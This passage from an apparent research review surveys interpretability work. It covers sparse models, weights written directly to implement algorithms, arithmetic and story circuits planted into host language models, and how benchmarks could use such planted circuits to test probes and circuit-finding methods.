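| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6 |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison, and sparsity clearly helps in that case. But most of the sparse models' weights have no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

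### Mechanisms written into the weights

Another approach is to write a known mechanism into a model. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 set the weights of small transformers in code, without training, and revise them after seeing each score. On 13 algorithmic tasks, every run reached 100 per cent on new examples. The smallest models to reach 100 per cent during the search had a median of 166 parameters.

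For the greatest common divisor, for example, one block of three ReLU units repeatedly replaces A and B with |A − B| and the smaller of the two. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are

(12, 18) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6) → (6, 0),

and the answer is 6.

The models for language tasks were cruder. One classifies film reviews as positive or negative by adding up evidence from 1,515 word patterns, and it reverses positive evidence that follows a word such as "not". Of the four kinds of language model, all except the one for detecting paraphrases did better than always giving the most common answer. The review model may be a more useful test case than a sorting program because it combines many weak clues, as real circuits often do.

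To check that the models were understandable, Mehta and colleagues asked a fresh session of Claude to rebuild each one from a description of at most 200 words. All the rebuilt algorithmic models were fully accurate, but their size is better evidence than their accuracy because Claude already knows how to sort numbers or find a common divisor. They had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times when Claude had no description.

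These models are still small and separate from any real language model. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto instead fine-tuned GPT-2-large to carry a compiled program's variables. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored 0 per cent on counting "x" and on checking brackets, so it had no working method for either. Fine-tuning barely changed how well it predicted ordinary text. But when they replaced the letter "y" in the counting task with "z", accuracy fell to 4.6 per cent. That swap does not change the number of "x"s, so GPT-2 had not learned a general counter.

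In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) calculates the weights of an arithmetic circuit and adds the circuit to Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B without training. The circuit occupies 1,140 extra residual stream dimensions in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The table gives accuracy on new addition, subtraction and multiplication problems with numbers of up to six digits.

| Version | Granite (%) | Qwen (%) |
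|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.7 | 73.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,800 examples | 42.2 | 61.7 |
| With the circuit | 96.7 | 99.7 |

Fine-tuning helped Granite but made Qwen worse. Adding the circuit hardly changed accuracy on 4,392 questions about reasoning and general knowledge, which went from 56.5 to 56.9 per cent for Granite and from 66.1 to 66.4 per cent for Qwen. The host is therefore a realistic language model, but the circuit is as tidy as those Tracr produces. It has its own dimensions, and a researcher could find it just by looking for them. When Sah rotated the dimensions, both arithmetic and language ability collapsed.

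*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) adds a whole trained story generator to Qwen3.5-0.8B as 40 extra layers. The generator predicts text less well than an earlier small story model, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894. It shares no learned parameters with Qwen, whose own layers contribute nothing while the generator writes. The generator would again be easy to find, though nobody wrote the program it learned.

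### What a test on planted circuits would need

The main experiments in these papers do not test probes or circuit searches on the planted mechanisms. Vergara-Browne and Soto propose benchmarks for this as future work.

For a realistic test, the circuit would have to share dimensions, and preferably heads, with the rest of the model. Rotating the residual stream would at least hide the boundary between the two. In Sah's models, however, the rescaling before each layer multiplies every dimension by its own factor, so a rotation would change what the model computes. We could probably avoid this by first moving those factors into the matrices that read from the stream. The remaining rescaling depends only on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. Rounding errors might still disrupt a circuit that relies on exact arithmetic.

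The answer key would also have to cover any mechanism the host already had. The original Qwen solved 74 per cent of Sah's problems, so a search that returned some of Qwen's original heads alongside the planted circuit might be right. Tasks on which the host scores zero before the circuit is planted, such as counting "x" in GPT-2, avoid this problem. Swaps on new inputs, including inputs unlike the training data, would then have to confirm that the model uses the planted variables.

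A test of probes should compare the host model containing the planted circuit with an unmodified copy. If a probe reads the carries in addition equally well from both, its accuracy is not evidence that it has found the planted variable. Researchers could also plant a decoy, a variable that the circuit computes but never uses. A probe should be able to read the decoy, but erasing or changing it should not affect the model's answers. Repeating the test with increasing overlap between the circuit and the host would show where each method begins to fail.

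Researchers can plant only mechanisms they can specify. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Planting a trained network, as Chawla and Dhiman did, would let researchers include such mechanisms in a test, but they would have no written program to score an explanation against.
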